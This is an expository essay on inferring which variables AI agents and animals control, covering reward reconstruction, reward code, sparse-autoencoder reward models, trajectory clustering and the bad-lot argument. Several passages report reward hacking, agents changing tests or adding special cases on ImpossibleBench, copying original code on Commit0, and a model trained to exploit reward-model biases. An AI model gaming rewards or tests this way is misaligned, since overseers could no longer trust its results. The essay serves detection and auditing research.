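Companies commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to score higher on the reward model. The language model may learn tricks that raise its score without improving its responses, which researchers call reward hacking. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, look for these tricks by reconstructing the reward from samples of the language model's responses before and after tuning, without needing to see the reward model.

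Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_E(y|x)$ the same for the tuned model. They assume that

$$\pi_E(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The units of $R$ here allow for the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original.) Taking logarithms gives

$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \log Z(x)$$

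If tuning made one response eight times as likely and left another's probability unchanged, the reward of the first is higher by $\log 8$, or about 2.1.

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. To avoid this, Beigi and colleagues mix one response from the tuned model with four from the original and train a reward network to pick out the tuned one. The network gives each response a score $R_i$ and chooses it with probability

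$$P_i = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

If the tuned response scores 2 and the others 0, the network picks it 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. $Z(x)$ is the same for all five responses, so it cancels.

They prove that this determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. This leaves far less freedom than in the follower's case because they treat a whole response as a single action, so there are no intermediate states where shaping could add a bonus. However, $R$ reflects only what tuning changed. If the original and tuned models both keep their paragraphs to about 80 words, paragraph length does not distinguish them and will not appear in the reward.

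The second stage makes the reward readable. The last step of the reward network is linear, $R = w \cdot h + \text{constant}$, where $h$ holds the activations just before it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites $h$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$ multiplied by strengths $f_i$, so the reward becomes a scorecard:

$$R \approx c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i, \qquad \omega_i = w \cdot d_i$$

Suppose a response has two active features, with strengths 2 and 0.5 and coefficients 0.6 and −0.4. Its score is $1.2 - 0.2 = 1.0$ above the constant $c$. The autoencoder's loss also penalizes errors in the reward, which should help the autoencoder keep features that vary little but affect the score.

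In the third stage, Beigi and colleagues collect responses that they know to be hacks and average each feature's contribution $\omega_i f_i$ over them. They compare this average, $\bar{H}_i$, with the feature's usual mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar{H}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A feature is suspect if $\bar{H}_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2. For example, a feature that adds 0.9 to the reward for hacks but usually adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 3 and is suspect. A feature that adds 1.5 for hacks but usually adds 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3, scores only about 0.3, even though it adds more to the reward.

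To check the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues tuned models with five known reward models. They report a correlation of 0.89 between the reconstructed and true rewards. In the detailed results, the ordinary correlation averages 0.885, and the rank correlation averages 0.865 and ranges from 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way about 86% of the time. When they tuned a new model with the reconstructed reward, GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of the first tuned model in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from identical models.

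They then used the total contribution of the suspect features to detect hacked responses. This method scored 0.86 to 0.91 for three kinds of hacking, where guessing would score 0.5. The reward itself and simple rules, such as checking the response's length, scored 0.58 to 0.79.

The third stage needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking that people have already recognized, so it finds features of known kinds of hacking. Beigi and colleagues list this as a limitation, though they also write that the method found each kind's typical features "without being told what to look for". The examples already provide much of that information. For overlong responses, the method found 22 features that concern elaboration, restatement, caveats and padded lists. These are more precise candidates than "length", but someone had to notice the long responses first. A researcher who doesn't know what she is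 looking for could skip this stage and start with the features that contribute most to the scorecard, whether or not they look like hacks.

### Rewards written as code

A reward can also take the form of a readable program. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give a language model recordings of an expert and of a random agent, and ask it to write reward functions in Python. They score each function $r$ by its fitness,

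$$f(r) = \text{average of } \log D_r \text{ over expert states} + \text{average of } \log(1 - D_r) \text{ over other states}$$

where $D_r$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reward that the function gives a state. The search repeatedly picks functions, favoring fitter ones, and shows the language model their code along with states they scored badly. The language model writes revised versions, and the best ones survive to the next round.

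On BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, eight expert recordings per task were enough to find rewards that scored expert states above other states in new recordings. An agent trained on a single GRACE reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward. GAIL, an older method that uses a neural network as the reward, reached 31% with 2,000 recordings per task. GRACE did worse on some individual tasks, such as opening the door that matched a key, where the agent succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward.

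Reward code provides unusually precise candidates. In one task, the agent has to go to an object. An early reward function counted the task as a success if the object was in a neighboring cell or had disappeared from the grid. A later version required the object to be in the cell directly in front of the agent. A researcher could tell these two candidates apart by turning the agent around when it arrives.

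The reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, shows why it is important to read the code and not just the comments. According to a comment, negative values of the first two numbers in the robot's state earn a bonus. Adding up the relevant lines shows that each number $s$ in fact contributes

$$-2s \ \text{ if } s > 0, \qquad -2.5|s| \ \text{ if } s < 0$$

This peaks at zero. In the usual layout for Hopper, the second number is the tilt of the body, so the code gives an upright body as a candidate, while the comment would give a body that leans one way. The same function also rewards another number, normally the forward speed, without any limit, so speed would have to be recast before it could be a candidate.

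GRACE can also miss part of a task. When the expert opened two doors in a set order, the reward functions often ignored the order. When the expert moved two balls to different rooms, some functions checked only that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, not where it dropped them. The expert always did both tasks correctly, so its recordings alone could not expose these errors. Sapora and colleagues report that adding a recording of the wrong behavior easily fixes such mistakes, but somebody has to think of the wrong behavior. The method also works poorly when the reward depends on something hard to program, such as recognizing a cat in an image.

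### Reward models with readable parts

Beigi and colleagues add a sparse autoencoder after the reward network has learned its task, so their scorecard is approximate. SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, makes the scorecard exact by building the features into the reward model. They first train a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a language model. They then discard the later layers, freeze the encoder, and train the rest on human preferences so that the reward is simply

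$$R = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. In the largest version, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any response. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with preferred responses, while the best of the other reward models they compared scored 72.5. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, so the readable features did not come at the cost of accuracy here.

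A feature for calculations and programming had a weight of about +0.0008, and one for harmful advice had a weight of about −0.0009. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe responses to risky prompts rose and other scores hardly changed. The feature descriptions are less reliable than the weights. GPT-4o labeled another positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but one of its three sample texts only invites the user to ask further questions, so the candidate might be politeness.

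Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, analyze an ordinary reward model instead. They rank features by

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total strengths in preferred and rejected responses, and the constant $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rates the top features for relevance to safety, and only those with the highest rating survive, which leaves 32 of 16,384. This makes sense for improving safety data, which was their aim. A researcher looking for controlled variables might be more interested in the features they discarded, because an unexpected pattern that separates preferred from rejected responses is something a policy could learn by accident.

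SARM and SAFER describe the reward model, not the language model trained with it. As the coin game showed, a policy can end up pursuing something other than what it was rewarded for.

### What a disturbance adds

A reward can fit past behavior well and still suggest the wrong reference value. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a classifier to distinguish expert responses from a language model's, and used its output as a reward. The classifier's only inputs were 44 terms built from eight features, which included scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and length. The terms were the features themselves, their squares, and their pairwise products.

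The squares let the reward represent a reference value, because a negative coefficient on squared length gives the reward a peak. However, the coefficients on length and squared length were both positive, so with the other features held at zero, the reward kept rising with length. The expert responses averaged 532 tokens. When Wiliński and colleagues froze this reward and trained a model on it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By then, the model's response scored higher than the expert's about 92% of the time. The original data probably contained few very long responses, so they gave little evidence that the expert would not write one. Refitting the classifier to the model's new responses during training kept the average near 648 tokens.

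A disturbance could have distinguished "as long as possible" from "about 530 tokens" before any retraining. The researcher would write the first 300 tokens of a response and let the expert (here another language model) finish it. If the expert controls total length, it should add about 230 tokens. If it adds its usual 530, it does not control total length.

The other methods leave similar pairs of candidates for the test to separate:

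| Source | Candidate | Rival that could fit the same recordings | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Amount of restatement in a response | Length of the response | Insert 200 words of new material halfway through. A model that controls length will write about 200 words less. |
| Sapora and colleagues | Each ball is in the correct room | Each ball has been dropped once | Carry a delivered ball back. An agent that controls the ball's location will fetch it again. |
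| Zhang and colleagues | Amount of ethical language | Number of polite offers of help | Put an offer of help at the start. A model that controls the number of offers will leave out its usual one at the end. |

Inserted text works as a disturbance because a language model's earlier output is part of its input, so the model can sense the change. This also makes the sensing check easy, since the researcher can remove the 200 inserted words from the model's input while still counting them toward the total. A model that controls length should then write its usual amount, making the full response 200 words too long.

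## Candidates from grouped behavior

A researcher can also find candidates by recording many episodes, grouping the similar ones, and looking for something that stays the same within a group even though the agent reaches it in different ways. This doesn't require access to the network's activations or any knowledge of its reward.

### From recorded episodes to a candidate

Suppose a robot moves around a simulated house. It starts each of 50 episodes in a random place, and the furniture is somewhere else each time. The researcher then takes four steps:

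1. Choose what to record, such as the robot's position and the position of each piece of furniture.
2. Represent each episode in a form that allows comparison. This could be the whole path, the network's activations along the way, a description in words, or only the final situation.
3. Group the episodes that are close together in this representation.
4. Within each group, look for a quantity that hardly varies although the robot's actions do.

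The groups depend on how the researcher represents each episode in the second step. If she uses the point on the floor plan where the robot stopped, she gets 50 scattered points. If she uses the robot's final position relative to each piece of furniture, she might find that it stopped half a meter from the armchair in 30 episodes and right beside the sofa in the other 20. Within the armchair group, the paths might range from 2 to 15 meters long. Distance from the armchair is then a candidate, with a reference value of half a meter.

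The different starting points also matter, because a robot that always starts in the same place and repeats the same movements will always stop in the same place, whether or not it controls anything.

Grouping is especially useful when the reference value changes. Take the modified follower, which stays three cells from the beacon on one signal and six on the other, and suppose the separation has a variance of 0.25 under each signal. If each signal is on half the time, both averages lie 1.5 cells from the overall average of 4.5, and the variance over the whole recording is

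$$0.25 + 1.5^2 = 2.5$$

Splitting the recording by signal makes the separation look ten times steadier.

### Which quantity is steady?

Biologists have applied this kind of reasoning to rats. When one rat tries to steal another's food, the rat with the food pivots away. Earlier work had described this dodge as a response whose angle depended on the food and on the robber's rank. *Behavioral Variability in the Service of Constancy* (Bell, 2014) reports an experiment that tracked seven dodging rats, each tested with a dominant and a subordinate partner and with two kinds of food. In any one context, the distance between the animals varied much less than the angle of the dodge or anything else the researchers measured. The robber's movement was correlated with the dodger's movement but not with the distance between them, as one would expect if the dodger was canceling the robber's approaches.

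Crickets also keep their distance from robbers, pivoting when a robber comes from the front and running straight ahead when it comes from behind. A researcher who grouped episodes by movement would separate the pivots from the runs and might look for a different purpose in each. She should also compare the groups with each other, because an outcome that several kinds of action share is a good candidate.

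Bell considers how to find a controlled variable without a hunch about what it is. One could track every possible parameter and pick the steadiest, but that would be a lot of work and could still miss the controlled one.

The ranking also depends on how one measures steadiness. Bell's tables use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. In the original follower's recording, the separation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an average of 3, so its coefficient is 17%. The follower's own position has a standard deviation of about 10. If the cells are numbered so that the follower's average position is 1,000, the coefficient for position is 1%, so position looks far steadier than separation.

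A safer method is to compare each quantity's variance with the variance it would have if the agent's actions were unrelated to the disturbances. One way to estimate this is to pair the beacon's path from one recording with the follower's path from another. If the two recordings are unrelated, the separation between the paired paths has a variance of about 200, which is 800 times the real figure. The follower's position has the same variance in either case, so it is ruled out as a candidate.

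### Mountain Car and later work

*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) gives an early, small example with a trained network. In the Mountain Car task, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is often too weak to climb directly, so it may first have to reverse up the left-hand hill to gain speed. The network receives the car's position and velocity and chooses its acceleration. Each step subtracts 1 point from the score, and reaching the goal adds 100.

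They ran the network from 100 starting states, spread evenly over the possible positions and velocities, and recorded the 64 activations of its second-to-last layer at every step. One algorithm compressed the 64 numbers to 13. Another cut each path wherever it changed quickly and grouped similar pieces. This produced 42 groups, compared with 17 without the compression. They preferred the 42 because several of the 17 seemed to mix different behaviors.

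Remman and Lekkas then labeled some of the groups from their own knowledge of the task. One group's label was accelerating to the right to climb to the goal, but one episode that began in that group then turned back for a run-up. They concluded that the policy had misunderstood this part of the task, and showed that forcing the first step to the left raised the episode's total reward from 17 to 22. A similar change to another episode raised the total from 37 to 41. The higher reward shows that the network's first step was a poor choice, but the label could still have been wrong, and the network may not have been attempting a direct climb.

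All the episodes ended with the car at the goal, which resembles the robot stopping near the armchair. But the simulator ends an episode as soon as the car arrives, so the recordings can't show whether the network would have kept the car there. To find out, a researcher would have to let the episode continue and push the car back down.

Mechanical energy, which combines the car's speed and height, may be a more interesting candidate. Remman and Lekkas point out that whether the car climbs directly or takes a run-up depends on whether it has enough energy. To test this candidate, a researcher could slow the car halfway up the hill. A network that controls energy should turn back for a run-up as soon as the car has too little, whereas one that only pushes toward the goal would keep accelerating to the right until the car rolled back.

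Later work suggests that the number of groups is largely the researcher's choice. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran episodes from starting points where a rival network had scored higher, then grouped whole episodes by the states they passed through. Their method keeps merging the two closest groups until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. Mountain Car gave three or four groups at every threshold they tried. For CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, raising the threshold from 10% to 30% of the largest merging distance cut the number of groups from about 100 to 4. For a simulated two-legged walker, the same change cut the number from about 1,500 to 445. A researcher can reasonably try several thresholds and look for candidates in each grouping.

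*'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) is a reproducibility study of an earlier method with the same name. It retried the method on recordings that included some from the submarine game Seaquest. There it found a strong link between one group and refilling the oxygen tank, but the other labels it checked remained unclear. In another comparison, one behavior appeared as a group when the method used 60 recordings but not when it used 250. The oxygen label names an action, but it suggests a good candidate variable, the oxygen level. If someone drains the tank early, an agent that controls the oxygen level should surface early, while an agent that surfaces on a fixed schedule will not.

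Recordings that look alike can also come from different policies, as Hu, Wang and Du (2025) point out in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If the beacon moves steadily to the right, the follower's path looks just like that of an agent that always walks right. Hu and colleagues group recordings by the policy that could have produced them. They train one imitator for each group and move each recording to the group whose imitator is most likely to have generated it. They also prove that several groupings can be equally valid. In the beacon example, only a recording in which the beacon turns around would distinguish the two agents.

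Researchers now do this kind of work on language model agents at a much larger scale. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from 345,667 recorded runs on 21 benchmarks and sorts them by model, task and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) before comparing behavior. *Taxi* (2026) groups single steps instead of whole runs, and can do this without having a language model read the steps.

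### Hodoscope

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for finding misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for. The tool compares groups of recordings, such as those of several models on one benchmark or of one model on two kinds of task, and points a human reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group. An action here is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file.

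First, a language model summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out the names of files and projects, so that two agents doing the same thing in different programs get nearly the same summary. An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for similar summaries. Next, a projection method called t-SNE plots each action as a point on a flat map, keeping similar actions close together where possible. Zhong and colleagues repeat points from the smaller groups at this stage so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.

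The tool then discards the repeated points and smooths each group's remaining points into a density, $\hat{f}_g(p)$, which is high where group $g$ has many actions near the point $p$. With $K$ groups, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at a given point. The difference for the first model is 0.30 minus the average of the other two, which is 0.27, and the map shows that region in red.

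A reviewer can explore the map by hand or follow a suggested order. The order starts with the action that has the highest weight and then repeatedly picks the one with the highest

$$\text{score}(i) = w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big) \cdot \min_{j \in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

where $x_i$ is the action's position on the map, $S$ is the set of actions already picked, and $w$ converts the density difference into a weight between 0 and 1. The second factor is the distance to the nearest action already picked, and it stops the reviewer from reading the same thing over and over. An action with a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.2 scores 0.2, so it comes after an action with a weight of 0.5 at a distance of 1.5, which scores 0.75.

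Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on over 63,000 actions from three testbeds. In Commit0, agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software library. ImpossibleBench contains tasks that no honest solution can pass, and the team compared one model's behavior on these tasks with its behavior on the original versions. The third testbed was SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix, on which the team compared the model iQuest with four others.

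To measure the effort saved, they counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of misbehavior. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases among the target group's actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Position of the first case with Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
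| Without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without the summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Using a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| In random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The saving is between 6-fold and 23-fold compared with random order. Comparing groups made a big difference only on ImpossibleBench, where misbehavior was rarest. The standard clustering method, which ranked actions by how badly they fitted the other groups' clusters, did poorly even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its settings, possibly because it can't distinguish a one-off oddity from a pattern that one model repeats.

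These figures come from an automatic rule in which misbehavior was already defined, whereas a person also has to recognize it. In the case studies, each discovery took the researchers under ten minutes and at most 12 actions. Two of the three problems were already known. The new one was in Commit0, where agents could find the original code instead of writing their own. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost 12 or 13 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, to within rounding, so they probably count successes on 16 libraries. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have gone from eight successes to three, and the others would have lost two each, some of which could be chance.

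A language model classified one such action from the SWE-bench testbed as routine. It identified the problem only after Zhong and colleagues described the loophole. Similarly, most viewers of the rubber-band video accepted the right answer once they heard it.

### From an unusual pattern to a candidate

Hodoscope finds actions, but the same action can serve different purposes. An agent that looks up the original code might be keeping the number of failed tests at zero, keeping its code close to the original, or keeping its working time short. It might also just have a habit of looking around before it starts. A researcher has to turn the pattern into candidate quantities before she can disturb any of them. She could, for example, give the agent a working solution that differs from the original. An agent that controls the number of failed tests would leave the solution alone, while one that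 controls resemblance to the original would keep editing it.

The repair of Commit0 was an accidental disturbance of this sort, because it removed one way of passing the tests. MiniMax-M2.5 then worked for 1,404 seconds instead of 376, as we would expect if it was still trying to pass by other means. But most of its solutions now failed, and an agent that is trying to pass but lacks the skill would look much the same as one that was never controlling the test results.

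ImpossibleBench gives a better clue because the map showed several separate clusters of misbehavior there, including changing the tests and adding special cases to the code, that could each make the tests pass. That shared outcome is a more promising candidate than anything inside a single cluster, as with the crickets that pivot or run.

This method can't detect behavior that all the groups share. If all three models in the earlier example had a density of 0.30, the difference would be zero, however common the action was. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It is serious for finding controlled variables, because agents that learned similar tasks may well control the same things. For instance, most coding agents probably rerun the tests after an edit. This would be good evidence for the number of failed tests as a candidate, but the map would hardly show it.

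A different comparison could help. Suppose a researcher sorts the follower's recordings by whether the beacon drifted left or right. The follower will take more steps to the left in one group and more to the right in the other, but the distribution of separations will be almost the same in both. If the follower had stood still, that distribution would have differed greatly between the groups. So the researcher could compute the density difference for both actions and outcomes, and look for an outcome that doesn't differ even though the actions do.

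### Labels and control blindness

Someone also has to identify what the episodes in a group have in common, and people tend to name a by-product of control instead of the controlled variable. Willett and colleagues call this mistake control blindness, and most viewers of their rubber-band video made it.

Some viewers thought the person keeping the knot over the dot was drawing a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the task was to copy or mirror the other person's movements. Inattention doesn't seem to explain these mistakes, because viewers told to watch the knot reported watching it far more than those told to watch the pen, but were hardly any better at working out what the person was doing.

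Willett and colleagues used a computer model to show where the drawing came from. Write $u$ for the displacement of the other person's pen, $v$ for that of the person controlling the knot, and $k$ for the knot's distance from the dot. In suitable units,

$$k = u + v$$

in both the horizontal and the vertical direction. Keeping $k$ at zero therefore requires $v = -u$, so the pen has to trace the other person's path in reverse. The model controlled only the knot's position and had no information about shapes, but its pen movements accounted for 97% of the variance in the real ones. It drew the kangaroos too.

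The fit also improved the candidate. The model's typical error was 7% of the range of movement when it kept the knot exactly over the dot, and 3% when it kept the knot slightly to one side. Willett and colleagues think the person was looking at the board from an angle and kept the knot where it appeared to cover the dot.

The equation implies that when control is good, the actions are roughly the disturbances in reverse, so grouping episodes by their actions will tend to sort them by what the environment did. If 50 people pulled on the other pen, the paths drawn by the person controlling the knot might fall into dozens of groups, even though the instruction never changed. For the follower, groups such as "long walk to the right" and "frequent turns" would describe the beacon's movement. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that ordinary clustering often picks up the structure of the environment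 or task rather than that of the policy.

Hodoscope's summaries could introduce the same mistake earlier, because their second line is a guess at the agent's motive. A language model that made the viewers' mistake would write "for drawing a picture", and that guess would then affect which actions appear near each other on the map. To find controlled variables, it may be better to replace that line with a description of what the action changed and what it left the same.

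Another precaution is to collect several labels for each group and turn each label into a quantity. Asking people which label sounds most plausible may not be enough. Willett and colleagues asked viewers how believable the correct answer was but not how believable the wrong ones were, so a wrong answer, such as a map of Crete, might have scored just as well.

### Asking the network

Language models can also propose labels for their own behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of one language model, most of them with a known quirk, such as adding errors when a user asks for spelling corrections. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the versions, so that each version would describe its own quirk. They also attached the adapter to new versions with behaviors that were not included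 in the adapter's training.

On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviors, an automated investigator with the adapter included the right behavior among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models. The model reported having 16 of the 52 behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, its output never mentioned the goal behind the behaviors, which was to score well with reward models.

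A researcher who used these reports as candidates would therefore have 16 means and would again have to ask what outcome they share. She would also get many false leads. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original model, the model often reported quirks from the training examples that it didn't have.

The adapter may have missed the goal partly because its training examples mostly describe actions. A researcher could train versions of the model that each hold some quantity near a set value, such as 200 words per answer, and teach the adapter to report the quantity and the value. Before training the adapter on them, she would have to test whether each version corrects for disturbances, such as text inserted into its answers, because a model can learn to write about 200 words without learning to compensate for added text.

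## How the list of candidates can fix the answer

A researcher can get a list of candidates from features, value heads, rewards or grouped behavior, and that list can determine the result before she disturbs anything. The controlled variable may be missing from the list while a proxy for it passes the test, or all the candidates may come from one vocabulary. She may also choose only disturbances that suit the list, or stop at the first candidate that passes.

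### A proxy passes when the controlled variable is missing

In a variant of the follower example, the beacon is a lamp swaying on top of a moving post. The follower stays three cells from the lamp, but the researcher has listed only the follower's distance from the post. The post's position has a standard deviation of 10 cells, like the original beacon's, and the lamp's sway has a standard deviation of $s$ cells.

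The follower's distance from the lamp still has a variance of 0.25, so its distance from the post has a variance of about $0.25 + s^2$. For a follower that stood still, the prediction is 100. Powers's standard of one tenth applies to typical deviations, so it allows one hundredth of the predicted variance. The distance from the post passes if

$$0.25 + s^2 \le 1$$

which holds for any sway up to about 0.87 cells.

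A bigger disturbance of the same kind makes the test more lenient. If the post wanders ten times as far and the loop gain stays the same, the condition becomes $25 + s^2 \le 100$, and the proxy passes with a sway of up to 8.7 cells. A researcher who wants a stricter test needs to move the lamp without moving the post, but she has no reason to do so until she has thought of the lamp.

### Candidates from one vocabulary

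People tend to list quantities they have words for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent usually went to the gem. The obvious conclusion is that it had learned to pursue color rather than shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this conclusion by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. Of 100 agents offered a green line and a yellow gem, many went to the line and others to the gem, although their training had differed only in the random seed.

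In the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training. In the red grid, the gem stands out as the yellow line did, and the green line doesn't. An agent that relies on the green grid will therefore seem to prefer shape, while one that relies on the red grid will seem to prefer color.

This account also predicts that agents that prefer a green line to a red one will prefer a yellow gem to a red line. In mazes with black backgrounds, the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second, which is fairly strong support but leaves room for other causes. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned something about shape after all.

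They also found that the network's input sometimes lacked details a person would see. The original software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, which made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time.

Suppose a researcher is studying an agent that relies on the green grid, and she lists "distance to the nearest yellow object" and "distance to the nearest line" as candidates. If she tests the agent only with yellow gems and red lines, the yellow candidate will pass, because the agent will follow the gem wherever she puts it. The correct candidate is "distance to the nearest object that is bright in the green grid", which few people would think to list. The list of concepts that Ahmed and colleagues used to name robot features has the same weakness, as do the terms a designer puts in a reward.

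### Disturbances that suit the list

The four disturbances in the follower's table separate all five candidates, but they may not rule out a variable missing from the list. Suppose the beacon also hums, and the follower controls how loud the hum sounds to it. It will stay three cells away after the beacon jumps to its other side, and the extra light, extra width and block won't affect the sound. The table has the same results for "distance in either direction", so the researcher would report distance. Turning up the hum would expose the mistake, but no candidate on her list would lead her to try it.

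Research on catching balls has had a similar problem. The straight path and Marken's alternatives to it are all optic variables, which describe how the ball appears to the catcher. The acceleration of the ball's apparent height, another leading candidate, is also an optic variable. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) describes the rival idea that catchers use their knowledge of gravity and the ball's size to predict where and when the ball will land. The two approaches often imply similar running paths, so watching more ordinary catches may not show which one catchers use.

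For a ball coming straight at the catcher, the predicted flight time at launch is

$$T = \frac{2D\,\dot\gamma}{g\,\theta}$$

where $D$ is the ball's diameter, $\theta$ is the angle it fills in the catcher's view, $\dot\gamma$ is how fast it rises in that view, and $g$ is the strength of gravity. If gravity is 10% weaker than a catcher assumes, she will expect the ball after only 90% of its actual flight time. Strategies based only on optic variables contain no assumption about gravity that could mislead her.

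Aguado and López-Moliner used virtual reality to vary gravity and ball size by 10% in either direction. Eleven people (one more was excluded) ran to catch balls launched from 40 meters away. The balls disappeared for the last tenth of each flight, and the runners received no feedback. Their paths and timing fitted the predictive model well, which suggests the distance between the catcher and the predicted landing place as another candidate, with a reference value of zero.

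The sample was small, but the experiment could distinguish between candidates that ordinary catches could not. Its design also reflected its own list of candidates, since gravity and size are the two constants in the new model. The simulation left out air resistance, so the experiment could not show whether people also allow for it.

### Stopping at the first pass

When the beacon moves along the row, all five of the follower's original candidates pass. Even if the right one is among them, a researcher who tests them in random order and stops at the first pass has only a one-in-five chance of naming it.

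The philosopher Kevin Davey gives an everyday example in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (2024). Someone wakes up to a mess in the kitchen he shares with two roommates and immediately blames the one he is on bad terms with. The accusation is plausible, and he has no rival explanation because he hasn't thought of the other roommate. If he calmed down, he would see that either could have done it.

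Davey argues that requiring people to consider a minimum number of explanations may not be enough, because an angry person could come up with seven before thinking of the one that matters. A researcher could likewise test seven candidates and miss the right one, particularly if she took all seven from the same autoencoder.

### The bad-lot argument

Davey's example comes from a debate about inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that people can only compare hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Believing a hypothesis, rather than just ranking it above its rivals, requires a reason to think that the truth is probably among the hypotheses compared.

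Van Fraassen and three other philosophers restated the argument in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997). They argued that even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, this would not be enough to justify believing the best one people have thought of.

In his book, van Fraassen considers three replies:

- People may have a natural gift for thinking of the right hypotheses. He answers that evolution selected for what worked in the past, which gives no reason to expect new theories to be true.
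- Scientists have to choose some theory to work with. He answers that circumstances can force someone to act but can't force her to believe. A walker stranded in the mountains may jump a crevasse although she will probably fall, because a night in the open is just as likely to kill her.
- Explaining the evidence well may at least make a hypothesis more probable. He answers that many theories nobody has formulated would explain it equally well. Since they contradict one another, most are false, and we know of nothing that sets ours apart.

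Van Fraassen admits he thinks he knows what is wrong with his answer to the third reply, but he maintains that the answer works against people who accept inference to the best explanation as a rule.

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén rejects three later defenses, two of them from the philosopher Peter Lipton. One of Lipton's is to compare a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén replies with the example of a house with a broken lock and overturned furniture. "There was no break-in" explains neither, so any hypothesis that explains them would beat its negation.

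Lipton also argued that scientists who rank theories reliably must have roughly true background theories, and so must be good at thinking of true theories. Dellsén replies that scientists can rank theories correctly by the available evidence even when their background theories are false, because evidence can be misleading.

The third defense is that no rule of inference can guarantee the quality of its inputs. Dellsén answers with the example of a person who hears scratching and little feet in the wall, then finds that some cheese has disappeared. The person has thought of only three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but still very unlikely. Dellsén suggests treating the best available explanation as a working hypothesis, which does not require believing it.

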